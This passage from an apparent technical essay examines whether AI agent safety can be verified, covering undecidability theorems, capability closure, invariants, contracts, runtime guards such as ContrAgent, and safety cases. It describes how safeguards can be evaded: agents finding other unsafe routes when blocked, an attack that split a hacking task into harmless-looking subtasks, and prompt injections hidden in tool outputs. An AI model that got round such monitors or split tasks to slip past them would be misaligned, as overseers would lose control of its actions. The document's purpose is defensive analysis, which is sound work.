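If a forbidden state is reachable, some finite chain of steps leads to it. Suppose each state has finitely many possible next states and an evaluator can list them. The evaluator can then check every chain of one step, every chain of two steps, and so on. Each length has finitely many chains, so the search eventually finds the forbidden state if it is reachable.

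A search that has found no failure must also run out of new states, as the Datalog program did, before it can prove that no failure exists. Otherwise, the next step may reveal one. For programs with unlimited memory, no method can confirm every safe case. If one could, an evaluator could run it alongside the search for failures until one of them gave an answer, which would solve the halting problem.

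Pérez-Acle (2026), in the preprint *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, gives an example based on Goldbach's conjecture, the unproved claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A short program checks 4, 6, 8 and so on, and opens a safe if it finds an exception. Mathematicians have found none below 4 × 10¹⁸. The program passed tests of up to a million steps, although the same kind of test caught a similar program, based on a false conjecture, at step 1,001. Nobody can currently certify the Goldbach program, but that could change if someone proves the conjecture. The difficulty comes from an open problem in mathematics, which Rice's theorem doesn't make unsolvable.

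### The finite-rulebook theorem

Pérez-Acle's main theorem concerns a gatekeeper who reads programs written by an AI assistant and decides which may run. The gatekeeper has one rulebook for permitted programs and another for forbidden ones. The theorem assumes that:

- the programs can express any computation, with no fixed limit on time or memory;
- the rules judge only what an observer can see a program do;
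- each verdict comes with finite evidence that a machine can check in finite time.

Given these assumptions, no pair of rulebooks can correctly sort all programs under any of the three rules that Pérez-Acle considers. The table shows which verdicts such evidence can support.

| Rule | Can evidence confirm every violation? | Can evidence confirm every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform a forbidden action | Yes | No |
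| Never let the published output depend on a secret | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |
| Any of these, over a fixed number of steps and requests | Yes | Yes |

A finite test can neither prove nor disprove the rule that every request eventually gets an answer, because an unanswered request may still be answered later, and an answered request doesn't guarantee that the next one will be.

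Pérez-Acle shows that the list of permitted programs must be incomplete by constructing a harmless program that it misses. The program searches for evidence that the rulebook permits it, and opens the safe if it finds any. If the rulebook did permit it, the program would open the safe and the rulebook would be wrong. A rulebook that makes no mistakes therefore never permits this program, so the program searches forever and never opens the safe. Pérez-Acle built such programs for four simple certifiers, and each was less than 1,000 characters longer than the certifier it was built for.

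A rulebook for recognising safe programs can be extended to cover a safe program it misses, but the new rulebook will miss another. The theorem therefore limits any method meant to recognise every safe program, but it doesn't show that a given agent lacks a safety proof. The difficult cases also seem to be rare among programs not designed to be difficult. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million short random programs, and about 1.6% of those with a known classification were unsafe. An eight-step test missed up to 30% of the unsafe ones, depending on program length, while a 128-step test missed none. These programs don't resemble an AI assistant's code, so the figures are weak evidence of how often a real gatekeeper would fail.

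### Agents with tools

Franco and Gershenson (2026), in the preprint *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, apply the halting problem to a language model that asks a computer to run programs. In their basic example, an agent runs a tool and, if the tool finishes, runs a dangerous program. The agent is therefore dangerous exactly when the tool finishes. Even someone who understood the model completely couldn't always predict whether the tool will finish, because the undecidability comes from the tool.

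The paper concludes that every certification method that makes no mistakes will miss some safe agent. It also accepts that the safety of one agent is a single proposition, which somebody could in principle prove, so its title is stronger than its theorem. Its negative results for guardrails rely on defining danger as running any program that behaves like a known dangerous one, but a bank that checks each payee, for example, doesn't need to recognise every program that might order a payment.

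*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026), also a preprint, is about systems that rewrite themselves. Under certain conditions, no algorithm can decide for every such system whether its next rewrite will preserve a safety property. Gumbau Mezquita infers that lasting safety can be certified only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing. This doesn't follow, because a system could alternate forever between a program that always outputs 0 and one that always outputs 1. If both programs are safe, anyone who knows the pattern can certify that the system will stay safe.

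### What the theorems leave open

An evaluator can avoid Rice's theorem by not trying to judge every program correctly. Linux's eBPF verifier admits an extension program only if it can prove the program safe, so it rejects some safe programs. More generally, Pérez-Acle proves that a gatekeeper can succeed if a checkable list contains everything it must admit and nothing forbidden.

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), another preprint, uses Rice's theorem to show that no procedure can decide for every model whether its outputs satisfy a given judge. It then proposes building AI only from machines that are guaranteed to halt. Gumbau Mezquita replies that exhaustive search can check one fixed finite system, but that no algorithm can decide every safety property across finite systems of all sizes. This second limit matters to someone certifying a design for machines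 of every size, but much less to a company with one agent on one computer.

Time limits also make the question decidable, but not necessarily easy. Under a limit of T steps, a program can run the gatekeeper on its own code and then contradict the verdict. A gatekeeper that is always right must therefore take roughly T steps on some programs, which is no faster than running them. Finite memory makes the question decidable only in principle, as with reachability. Franco and Gershenson reach a similar conclusion for agents with limited context, stored values and tool running time. Safety is decidable for these agents if a procedure can also recognise the dangerous programs, but the general problem is PSPACE-complete, so probably no method is fast in every case.

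Randomising the checker doesn't avoid these limits. Pérez-Acle proves that if a randomised checker were right at least two-thirds of the time on every program, a deterministic procedure could also decide every case. Despite these theorems, an evaluator can still estimate how often one system fails on inputs from a stated population. Kaur's limits on such estimates come from sample size and the rarity of failures, not from undecidability.

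### Missing assumptions

Web Directions' essay *The Problem with "Mathematically Proven" Claims About LLMs* criticises headlines that turn a conditional theorem into a general claim about AI. One example is the coverage of a 2024 paper by Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, which proved that hallucination is inevitable if any failure to reproduce the output of a computable function counts as a hallucination. The essay points out that a pocket calculator would hallucinate by that definition. The paper exempted models that receive extra information about the right answer, but the popular accounts left this out.

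The essay recommends asking what a proof modelled, what it assumed, whether real systems meet those assumptions, and whether its authors reject the broad reading. Santos-Grueiro and Pérez-Acle both state limits that a headline could easily omit. The titles of the other two papers themselves suggest the broad reading, although Franco and Gershenson accept that one agent could be proved safe, and Gumbau Mezquita accepts that one finite system could be checked exhaustively.

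In all three of the essay's examples, deployed systems fall outside the theorem's assumptions. The same is often true of the undecidability results, because real agents run on finite machines and usually have time limits. Underdetermination is harder to dismiss, because its assumptions hold exactly for a company that knows only how its agent behaved on 400 inboxes.

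## Why parts that pass can form a whole that fails

A system built from several parts can fail even if the tests of each part were complete. Suppose the company adds a records agent to correct names and bank details in the register of approved suppliers. This agent can edit the register but can't pay anyone. The purchasing agent can pay only suppliers on the register, which it can't edit. Neither agent can pay an unapproved supplier alone, but together they can, because the records agent can add Northfield Ltd to the register and the purchasing agent can then pay it.

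The company's suite would mark that payment as a pass, since its scorer compares the ledger with the register and Northfield is now on the register. A bank connection that rejects payees missing from the register would also let the payment through. Both checks work only if managers alone can write to the register, which is no longer true.

Cosimo Spera, of the company Minerva CQ, gives a mathematical account of such failures in two preprints from March 2026. *Capability Safety as Datalog* (Spera, 2026) connects the account to database theory, and *From Workflow Automation to Capability Closure* (Spera, 2026) applies it to customer service. The second preprint's business case projects a net value of $20.7 million a year for a large telecoms company, though Spera states that the case contains no production measurements.

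### Capabilities and joint preconditions

A capability is something an agent can do. A capability hypergraph is a finite set of capabilities with a finite set of rules of the form S → T, where S and T are sets of capabilities. A rule fires when every capability in S is present, and adds every capability in T.

The closure of a set A, written cl(A), is everything the rules can produce from A, including A itself. A set is safe if its closure contains none of the capabilities that someone has listed as forbidden. A minimal unsafe set is an unsafe set that becomes safe if we remove any one of its members.

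Let e be the ability to edit the register, p the ability to release payments, and f the ability to pay an unapproved supplier, which is forbidden. The only rule is {e, p} → {f}. Then:

- cl({e}) = {e}, so the records agent is safe.
- cl({p}) = {p}, so the purchasing agent is safe.
- cl({e, p}) = {e, p, f}, so the two together are unsafe.

This proves that two safe sets of capabilities can have an unsafe union, which Spera calls the non-compositionality of safety. It can happen only when some rule requires more than one capability at once. If every rule had a single precondition, we could trace any forbidden capability back to one starting capability, and the agent that held it would already have been unsafe.

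Safe agents can form an unsafe team exactly when at least one minimal unsafe set has two or more members. If one agent gets one member of that set and another agent gets the rest, each is safe alone but the pair is unsafe. If every minimal unsafe set has just one member, an unsafe team must contain an agent that was already unsafe by itself. Spera words the theorem as if it held for every set of rules and adds that any system with joint preconditions will show the effect. The proof gives only one example, and the general claim is false because a joint precondition may lead to nothing forbidden.

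Testing agents separately can therefore be enough if the test is stricter. The forbidden payment requires someone to edit the register, so if no agent can edit it, no team of agents, however large, can make the payment. The company had that guarantee before it added the records agent.

### The translation into Datalog

Each rule of a hypergraph becomes a Datalog rule without variables, and one more rule marks the forbidden outcome:

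```
Has(pay_unapproved) :- Has(edit_register), Has(release_payment).
Forbidden :- Has(pay_unapproved).
```

The agents' capabilities are the program's starting facts, and the facts it ends with are exactly the closure. Spera shows that the translation also works in reverse, so the two descriptions are equivalent.

The calculation is fast. The computer counts each rule's missing preconditions, lowers the count by one each time a precondition is met, and applies the rule when the count reaches zero. With n capabilities and m rules with at most k preconditions each, the running time grows in proportion to n + mk.

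The database argument about reachability does not apply to this model. Every round adds at least one capability or ends the process, so the number of rounds needed is at most the number of capabilities, which the evaluator knows in advance. For a fixed set of rules, the company could replace the recursive program with a list of the minimal unsafe sets and check whether a team's combined capabilities contain any set on the list. Recursion is necessary only if a single query has to work for every possible set of rules.

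As Spera acknowledges, logicians already knew that such rules correspond to joint preconditions, so much of the translation is a change of notation. But it lets us use existing database methods. One method records which facts and rules led to a conclusion, so a reviewer can check a warning step by step. Another updates the results after a change. For example, if the company connects a new tool whose preconditions aren't all in the closure, nothing else needs recalculating.

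Spera's main new theorem is that the saving from such updates can grow without limit. The theorem concerns an "audit surface", which, among other things, ranks the capabilities that a system can't yet reach by how much each would unlock. In the examples meant to prove this, the system can already reach every capability, so there is nothing to rank. The examples therefore don't show that updates save a lot of work, though they may well do so.

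### The complexity claims

The definition of a minimal unsafe set gives a fast way to check whether a given set is one. We compute the closure of the set, then the closure with each member left out in turn, so a set of ten capabilities takes eleven closures. Spera states that this problem is coNP-complete, which would mean that probably no method is fast in every case. Since a fast method exists, the problem can be coNP-complete only if P = NP, which few computer scientists believe.

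The paper bases the claim on Thomas Eiter and Georg Gottlob's 1995 work on minimal transversals. A transversal of a family of sets is a set that shares at least one member with every set in the family. Checking whether a given transversal is minimal is also easy, for the same reason.

Listing all the minimal unsafe sets can take much longer because there may be so many. If a forbidden action has 20 preconditions and two different tools can supply each one, more than a million minimal combinations of tools are unsafe. Computer scientists call a listing method output-polynomial if its running time grows no faster than some power of the combined size of the input and the list. Spera claims that such a method exists here, on the grounds that Eiter and Gottlob found one for minimal transversals. But earlier in the same paper, Spera correctly describes listing minimal transversals as a central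 open problem. Michael Fredman and Leonid Khachiyan published a method in 1996 that comes close, but its running time is slightly more than polynomial.

The claim about minimal unsafe sets is true all the same, though it needs a different argument:

1. Start with the sets that contain a single forbidden capability.
2. Take any minimal unsafe set B found so far and any rule S → T. Remove the members of T from B and add the members of S. The new set is also unsafe, because the rule can restore whatever we removed.
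3. Drop members of the new set until it is minimal, and repeat until no new sets appear.

This procedure finds every minimal unsafe set. If it missed one, X, the closure of X would still contain a forbidden capability, and so would contain a set on the list. If we undo the rules that built the closure one at a time, Step 2 ensures that what remains always contains a set on the list, even when only X is left. Since X is minimal, it must be that set, so the procedure didn't miss it. Claudio Lucchesi and Sylvia Osborn used the same idea in 1978 to find the keys of a database table.

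The company would want a slightly different list, containing only tools it can assign. It can give an agent the ability to edit the register, but nobody assigns "pay an unapproved supplier" as a tool. Producing this restricted list is at least as hard as the open problem, because the tools can represent the members of any family of sets. But the company can check a particular team without a list, by computing a single closure.

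The customer-service paper misapplies another classical theorem. Spera recommends that a system always offer the capability that would unlock the most others, and claims that this achieves at least 63% of the best possible result. The theorem behind that figure requires diminishing returns: a capability must never add more later than it would have added earlier. Joint preconditions can violate this condition. If an agent needs both a catalogue and an eligibility check to sell a service, adding the eligibility check first gains only the check itself, while adding it after the catalogue gains both the check and the ability to sell.

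### The telecoms example

Spera's worked example is a hypothetical telecoms company with 12 capabilities, two of them forbidden. One is changing a customer's payment method or amount, which no rule produces. The other is exporting account data in bulk. The example has six rules:

| Preconditions | Capabilities added |
|---|---|
| Classify the customer's intent | Read billing history; query the service catalogue |
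| Classify intent and look up the customer | Read payment history |
| Look up the customer | Log a dispute; check credit eligibility; check service eligibility |
| Read billing history and check credit eligibility | Apply a credit |
| Query the catalogue and check service eligibility | Add or upgrade a service |
| Read billing history and read payment history | Export bulk account data (forbidden) |

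The billing agent starts with the ability to classify intent, look up customers, read billing history, log disputes and check credit eligibility. The payment agent can classify intent, look up customers and read payment history. According to Spera, each agent is safe alone, but together they can export account data.

The rules don't support this. An agent that can classify intent gains access to billing history. If it can also look up customers, it gains access to payment history, and the last rule then lets it export the data. Both agents start with those two abilities, so both are unsafe alone. The effect does occur under these rules when one agent can only classify intent and the other can only look up customers, because each is safe alone but the pair is not.

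The same oversight affects the proposed safeguard, a gate that blocks any team whose capabilities include a listed minimal unsafe set. Spera lists two such sets, but the rules produce five. One of the missing sets is classifying intent and looking up customers. In Spera's sample session, the gate marks a team with only those two capabilities as safe, even though the paper lists both billing history and payment history among what that team can reach. Computing the team's closure would have caught the error.

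Another proof in the customer-service paper includes several pairs of agents that don't work, and a correction beginning "Wait", before it reaches a pair that does. The details of both preprints need checking before anyone builds on them.

### The 900 sessions

Spera reports that 42.6% of 900 recorded agent sessions contained at least one joint precondition (95% confidence interval 39.4% to 45.8%). The share was 47.4% among the 500 sessions from ToolBench G3, a public benchmark in which models call a variety of online services, and 36.5% among the 400 from TaskBench, a public benchmark that represents tasks as graphs of tool calls.

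For ToolBench, a program inferred the joint preconditions from the session records by looking for capabilities that needed several others at once and that no series of single preconditions could explain. Two people also labelled 50 of the sessions by hand and agreed well with each other (kappa = 0.81), but this does not show how accurate the program was. TaskBench comes with its own dependency labels, which makes its figure more reliable. Spera planned to repeat the study on two more benchmarks but gave no results for them.

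The study also compared ways of planning the tool calls. When branches of the work finished at different times, a conventional workflow planner made a call with only some of its preconditions present in 38.2% of the sessions with joint preconditions. A planner based on the hypergraph never did, because it is designed to wait for every precondition before making a call.

The 38.2% is harder to interpret because Spera describes the sessions with uneven timing as 280 sessions from ToolBench, but only 237 ToolBench sessions had a joint precondition. The percentage must therefore cover fewer than 280 sessions or include some in which no violation was possible.

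The sessions behind these results came from the two benchmarks, and a violation was a premature tool call, such as adding up two invoices when only one had arrived. Spera's *Capability Safety as Datalog* incorrectly describes the sessions as coming from the 12-capability telecoms deployment, and each violation as two safe sets that together reach something forbidden. The study suggests that joint preconditions are common in tasks that use several tools, but it doesn't estimate how often safe agents combine into an unsafe system.

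### From the model to real agents

The theorem assumes that a team can do anything its members' combined capabilities allow. Many companies put different employees in charge of supplier records and payments, so that a fraud needs two people. Accountants call this separation of duties. In Spera's model, those two employees are an unsafe team, however unlikely they are to collude.

The assumption is more reasonable for AI agents. The purchasing agent might only have to ask the records agent to add Northfield, and one person may direct many agents at once. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a cyber espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. A hacking group had Claude divide the work into harmless-looking subtasks, which other Claude agents carried out. A safeguard that judged each subtask separately could easily have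 missed the campaign's purpose.

The model also needs a complete list of rules. The company would know about the rule {e, p} → {f} only if somebody had considered how an editable register affects payments. Like missing rows in the step table, missing rules can only make a system look safer than it is. Finding such rules is a large part of testing's purpose. A set of 100 capabilities contains 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, any of which could be dangerous. Spera proposes learning the rules from session logs, but concedes in the customer-service paper that rare combinations are the most likely to be dangerous and may need targeted tests.

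In the model, an extra capability never makes a system safer. Conveniently, this means that if a whole team is safe, every smaller team drawn from it is safe too. But it also means the model can't represent capabilities that prevent harm. Suppose the company adds a third agent, which compares each change to the register with managers' approvals and freezes payments it can't match. The real system becomes safer, but the model still derives the forbidden payment because both preconditions are present.

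The company could get around this by adding "payments are unchecked" as a third precondition and treating the new agent as removing that capability. It would then need to know every way somebody could switch the check off. Spera acknowledges that the Datalog equivalence doesn't directly cover capabilities that can be revoked. Yet the customer-service paper concludes that a team needs no safety check when an agent leaves, which would be bad advice if the departing agent was the one that froze suspicious payments.

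## Compositional evaluation: contracts and invariants

The company could avoid testing every chain its two agents might produce together if it found a condition that holds at the start and that no single step can break. Such a condition holds after any number of steps, so checking single steps can support a claim about chains of every length.

### Invariants

Let s be the start state, and let Inv(x) mean that the condition holds in state x. The evaluator has to prove three statements:

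1. Start: Inv(s).
2. Preservation: for all x and y, if Inv(x) and Step(x, y), then Inv(y).
3. Exclusion: for all x, if Inv(x), then x is not forbidden.

The start and preservation statements make the condition an invariant, and the exclusion statement makes it useful. All three are first-order, although no first-order query can express reachability. Together they can still show that the system never reaches an excluded state, because somebody has supplied the condition.

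Agents A and B from the database argument show the difference. Their chains of 20 calls look the same in every window of up to 19 calls. In agent A, the condition must hold at the start state and fail at the forbidden payment, so some call on the chain leads from a state where it holds to one where it fails. A check of single calls will find that call, whatever condition the evaluator chose. In agent B, a condition that holds at exactly the states on the start state's chain satisfies all three statements.

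Every safe system has at least one suitable condition, "this state is reachable from the start", but using it requires already knowing which states are reachable. Instead of searching chains, the evaluator therefore has to find a condition that is simple enough to state and check. Preservation must hold for all states, and no test could run every case, so the evaluator has to prove it from the system's code.

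For the purchasing agent, the register of suppliers no longer proves approval, because the records agent can edit it. Suppose instead that managers create approval records through a form that no agent can use, and that each record has an expiry date. A supplier is payable if the bank connection would accept a payment to it. A state is now forbidden if the ledger shows a payment to a supplier that had no unexpired approval record when the payment was made.

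The obvious condition, "the ledger shows no forbidden payment", holds at the start and excludes the forbidden states, but some steps break it. If the ledger shows no forbidden payment but Northfield is payable without approval, one call can make the forbidden payment. The company therefore adds the clause that every payable supplier has a current approval record. Payments now preserve the condition because the bank connection pays only payable suppliers, all of whom have approval.

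Other steps can still break the new clause. If every supplier on the register is payable, the records agent breaks the clause by adding Northfield. A manager who withdraws an approval also breaks it, unless the same operation makes the supplier unpayable. An approval record might also expire at midnight, breaking the clause while neither agent is doing anything. In *Ceci n'est pas une pipe*, a mathematical account of when an AI system may rely on a message, Alglave and Cousot (2026) point out that blocking bad actions isn't enough to maintain a condition, because steps outside the system's control must preserve it too.

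One repair fixes all of these cases. The bank connection looks up the approval record and makes the payment in a single operation, and refuses to pay if the record is missing or out of date. A supplier without a current record can then never be paid, whatever the register contains. The proof holds for any output from the language models, provided that this code is their only route to the bank and they can't create approval records.

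### Contracts between components

When different teams build the parts of a system, each needs to know what it can expect from the others. In the early 1980s, the computer scientist Cliff Jones proposed a way to specify programs that run at the same time and share memory. Each program's specification states what it relies on from the others and what it guarantees to them. Benveniste, Nickovic and Henzinger (2014), in *Compositional Contract Abstraction for System Design*, describe a similar use in supply chains, where a company subcontracts parts and needs them to work once assembled.

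The general theory is the subject of *Contracts for System Design*, by Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues. A contract consists of an assumption A about a component's surroundings and a guarantee G about the component itself, both of them sets of possible behaviours. A component with the set of behaviours M meets the contract if

M ⊆ G ∪ (not A)

A component meets a contract if everything it does either satisfies the guarantee or happens when the assumption is false. If the assumption can never be true, every component meets the contract, so an evaluator should first check that the assumption can be true.

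The company might have these two contracts:

| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Records agent and the code that saves its edits | Only managers create approval records | The register lists only suppliers with a current approval record |
| Purchasing agent and the bank connection | The register lists only suppliers with a current approval record | Payments go only to suppliers on the register |

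The joint contract guarantees everything that the two components guarantee. Its assumption is the weakest one that, combined with either component's guarantee, implies the other component's assumption. Here, the records agent guarantees what the purchasing agent assumes, so the joint contract only has to assume that managers alone create approval records. In Spera's proof that safety is non-compositional, the unsafe team had no contract to stop the records agent from adding unapproved suppliers.

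Circular assumptions need more care. Suppose the records agent copies suppliers from the purchasing agent's notes, and the purchasing agent copies them from the records agent's register. Each agent guarantees that its list contains only approved suppliers if the other's list does. If Northfield, an unapproved supplier, is on both lists, both assumptions are false, so both agents meet their contracts even though both lists are wrong.

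Adding time to the contracts solves this. Each agent guarantees that its list will be correct after call k + 1 if the other's list was correct up to call k. Since both lists are correct at the start, they are correct after the first call, therefore after the second, and so on. The same method doesn't work for guarantees that something will eventually happen. If each agent guarantees to send a message after receiving one from the other, both can wait forever without breaking their contracts.

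### When the component is a language model

*When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026), a study of how programs use language models, helps to show which parts of a contract an evaluator can prove. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) distinguishes three levels of assurance:

- Prompt-only: the program tells the model about the constraint and never checks it.
- Code-checked: the program tests the model's output and rejects or repairs violations.
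- Capability-bound: the component can't violate the constraint because it lacks the necessary tool.

The rule that the records agent must not add unapproved suppliers is prompt-only if it is just an instruction to the agent, code-checked if code checks each edit against the approval records, and capability-bound if the agent has no write access. Only the prompt-only version has to be tested by sampling the model's behaviour.

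Code can't check everything, though. Suppose managers approve suppliers by email, and the company uses a language model to turn their emails into approval records. The invariant must now also require that every approval record match an approval that a manager really gave. An email that says "Fine by me once legal has signed off" is not yet an approval. Deciding what such an email means takes judgement, so the evaluator can only estimate how often the model gets it wrong.

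Let e be the chance that reading one email breaks the invariant, given that it held before. If it breaks at all, it must break for the first time at one particular email, and the chance of that is at most e for each email. The chance that it breaks anywhere in n emails is therefore at most

n × e

The bound doesn't require the errors to be independent, and it still holds if e is the average chance of a first break over the n emails.

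If any of the 1,000 calls in a month could break the invariant, e would have to be at most 1 in 20,000 to keep the bound at 5%. By the rule of three, that takes about 60,000 clean items, close to the 58,400 that the (1 − e)ⁿ formula requires. The invariant helps by reducing n, the number of calls that could break it. If code protects everything else and the model reads only 20 approval emails a month, e can be as high as 0.25%, and 1,197 clean emails are enough. Covering a year of 240 emails takes about 14,400. Unlike a proof of preservation, which covers chains of any length, sampling covers only chains of limited length, because the bound reaches 100% when n reaches 1/e.

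The test emails also have to resemble those the model will receive. If a fraudster finds wording that always fools the model, e is 1 for emails that use it, however well the model did in the test. The company could ask managers to confirm each new record with a click, which would turn the clause back into something that code can check.

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of sum for several safeguards in a row. It describes a care robot whose plan must pass a check against its instructions and policies, then a check of its surroundings, while further checks control its movements. If these three layers meet their guarantees with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, all three do so with probability at least p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2. So if each layer works 99% of the time, all three work at once at least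 97% of the time, whether or not their failures are related.

The paper also offers a supposedly tighter lower bound, which adds the probability that each pair of layers fails together, but this formula is wrong. If all three layers fail together 10% of the time and never separately, the system is safe 90% of the time, but the formula gives 100%. Layers that rely on the same language model may well fail together, and that is when people would most want to use the formula. An exact alternative multiplies the probability that the first layer works by the probability that each later layer works given that all the earlier ones did. Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet has a good method for estimating these probabilities from agents' runs, where each step depends on earlier ones, and that a new model requires new estimates.

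### What a guard needs to observe

A guard is code that accepts or blocks each action a system proposes. In the main example from Alglave and Cousot, an agent helps a woman called Oma renew her passport. The agent checks her draft application and records that it is ready. Oma then edits a required field. The successful check is still in the agent's context, but it applies to the old draft. A guard that consults only the readiness service can't detect whether Oma has edited the draft.

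A safe guard accepts an action only if the action would be acceptable in every possible world that matches the observations. Alglave and Cousot prove that this is also the most permissive safe rule, because any guard that accepts more will sometimes accept an unacceptable action. The rule depends on a list of possible worlds that somebody has to supply. Leaving a real possibility off the list can make the guard unsafe, while adding worlds can only make it stricter. An evaluator who is unsure what might happen can therefore include extra worlds, though the guard may then block more actions.

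Ideally, a guard would allow every acceptable action and block all others. This is possible exactly when no two situations that look the same to the guard require different decisions. Suppose a manager withdraws Northfield's approval by phone and nobody has updated the record. The bank connection reads the same record as it would without the call. If such calls are possible, a safe guard has to block every payment to Northfield, including the legitimate ones. To avoid this, the guard needs another observation, such as the manager's confirmation, because no analysis of the record can reveal whether the approval was withdrawn by phone.

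Choosing the observations can be difficult too. Each service that the guard might consult distinguishes some acceptable worlds from some unacceptable ones. The guard needs a set of services that together distinguish every acceptable world from every unacceptable one. This is a version of the set cover problem, which involves covering a collection of items with as few of the available sets as possible. Alglave and Cousot show that deciding whether k services are enough is NP-complete, even if every service can give only two answers and only one world is unacceptable. A company with ten services can still try all 1,023 combinations. Listing the possible worlds will usually be harder, and the people who build the system have to do it themselves because the theory doesn't include a method for it.

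### Checking real agents

Researchers have begun to apply these ideas to agents, both before and during a run. *Agents as Software* (Barke and Murali, 2026) describes how a program could check a customer-service agent before anyone uses it. The program first checks that each tool call has valid arguments, such as a refund no larger than the order, and that the agent can get them from a reliable source. It then looks for any path to the refund tool that skips a required step, such as confirming that the customer has returned the item.

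The program can search for such paths using abstract interpretation, a method Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977. It replaces the system's detailed states with coarse descriptions, such as a list of the facts established so far, and explores everything the coarse version could do. The coarse version must allow everything the real system can do, so if it can't reach an early refund, neither can the real system. A path it does find may be a false alarm. Barke and Murali's essay sets out a research agenda and doesn't measure how well this works on agents.

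Other methods check each tool call during the run. *ToolGate* (2026) gives each tool a precondition that determines whether a call may go ahead and a postcondition that determines whether its result may update the system's recorded state. In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) write contracts about the order and content of tool calls, such as "no refund before approval, and none above $42". Their program, ContrAgent, updates each contract's status after every event, and the computation per event doesn't grow with the length of the run.

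The test used SOPBench, a benchmark in which customer-service agents have to follow written procedures. Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted 40 tasks in each of seven areas, including banking and healthcare.

| Safeguard | Success on permitted tasks | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure included in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| Second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
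| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

With a weaker model, the prompt blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%. That fits the theory, because the check doesn't depend on which model proposes the call. But the researchers built the contracts from the same procedures that the benchmark uses to decide what is forbidden. The 98% therefore measures how well ContrAgent enforces known rules, not whether those rules cover everything that could go wrong. ContrAgent also grew out of software from Sponsio Labs, where two of the three researchers work.

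Contracts can also reveal violations that a benchmark's own scorer doesn't check for. The scorer for τ²-bench, another customer-service benchmark, checks only the final state of the database. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the correct state in all four attempts on 25% to 60% of tasks, depending on the area, but on every one of those tasks it broke a rule in at least one attempt. This sounds worse than it is, because nearly all the successful runs broke a rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn.

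Blocking an agent's unsafe actions can leave it unable to finish its task. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi et al., 2026) reviews 38 studies of how to specify, verify and enforce safe behaviour in agents. In one of these, *The Verifier Tax* (2026), safeguards blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. The SOPBench results are far better, but we can't tell why from this comparison because the agents, tasks and safeguards all differ. Dantas and colleagues found that the guarantees from runtime monitoring cover only single steps or short runs, and they gave seven of the field's nine main claims the lowest rating for certainty of evidence.

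Fixed suites are useful for testing hand-offs between components. An evaluator can check a sample of the records agent's edits against what the purchasing agent assumes, then test the purchasing agent on inputs that satisfy the assumption. But the logs need a clear format. Barke and Murali imagine a rule that nobody may acquire a file twice without a release in between. If an agent passes a file to a sub-agent, the release might be recorded before the sub-agent starts in one log and after it finishes in another, so the same run would satisfy the rule in the first log and violate it in the second.

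### Combining the evidence in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The reasoned case that the EU's code requires is similar. The company's safety case could combine proofs about its code with test results for the email reader:

| Claim | Evidence | When it no longer holds |
|---|---|---|
| The bank connection pays only suppliers with a current approval record | Proof from the code | Somebody adds another route to the bank |
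| Apart from the email reader, no agent can create approval records | Access permissions | An agent obtains a manager's password |
| The email reader records only real approvals, with at most a 5% chance of any error in 20 emails | 1,197 clean test emails, at 95% confidence | The model or the kind of email changes |

Together, these support the claim that the company has at most a 5% chance of making an unapproved payment in a month with 20 approval emails. More tests of the purchasing agent would add nothing, because the argument holds whatever the agent outputs. The company should test the email reader further or replace it with the form. With the form, the case would cover chains of any length.

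### Harms that the contracts leave out

This evidence covers only the written rules. Suppose the records agent, which is allowed to correct bank details, replaces an approved supplier's account number with Northfield's. Every payable supplier still has a current approval record, and the bank connection accepts the payment, but Northfield gets the money. The company can prevent this by having managers approve account numbers as well as names, but only if somebody anticipates the problem.

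In Barke and Murali's example, a rule lets an agent answer an email unless it came from a no-reply address. An agent that reads the email, leaks a password and then answers has obeyed the rule. They suggest allowing only listed actions, in this case reading and answering emails, so that the leak counts as a violation even though nobody foresaw it. This helps when the harm requires an extra action, but less so when a permitted action causes it, such as sending an answer that contains the password.

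*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that leaks sensitive information while moving a work meeting to make room for a medical appointment. The paper proposes analysing possible hazards first and then controlling where private information may flow. This gives designers a systematic way to look for missing rules, but they still have to recognise the hazard.

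Even a rule that people have thought of can be mistranslated into formal language. On one benchmark that Dantas and colleagues cite, language models correctly translated between 24.8% and 34.2% of ordinary-language descriptions into a formal planning language. A checker that works correctly would still enforce a mistranslated rule. Xiao and colleagues have their contracts translated back into ordinary language so that a person can review them.

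Some harmful interactions don't pass through any interface that the contracts cover. Xiao and colleagues replayed recorded attacks on 22 language models in AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides an attacker's instructions in emails, search results and other tool outputs. ContrAgent reduced the attackers' success rate from 18.0% to 5.3%. In 82% of the attacks that ContrAgent missed, the agent made no malicious tool call, for example because the attacker only wanted it to write something in its reply. In the rest, the agent made a harmful call using values that were legitimate in themselves.

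Messages between agents can cause similar problems. Bensalem and colleagues note that a series of true statements can lead another agent to a false belief, even if no message looks malicious. Their contracts cover only a single agent, and they propose an extra layer that would trace each instruction back to a person authorized to give it. This layer would catch a forged instruction more easily than a misleading selection of facts.

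Such a message matters less for the purchasing agents if it can only change what they try to do, because the bank connection still checks every payment. It matters more for the email reader, whose judgement is part of the safety case. Barke and Murali suggest using failed runs to find missing rules, which people would review before adding them to the contracts. This works only if the tests can produce failures that the existing rules don't describe.

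## Dynamic evaluation

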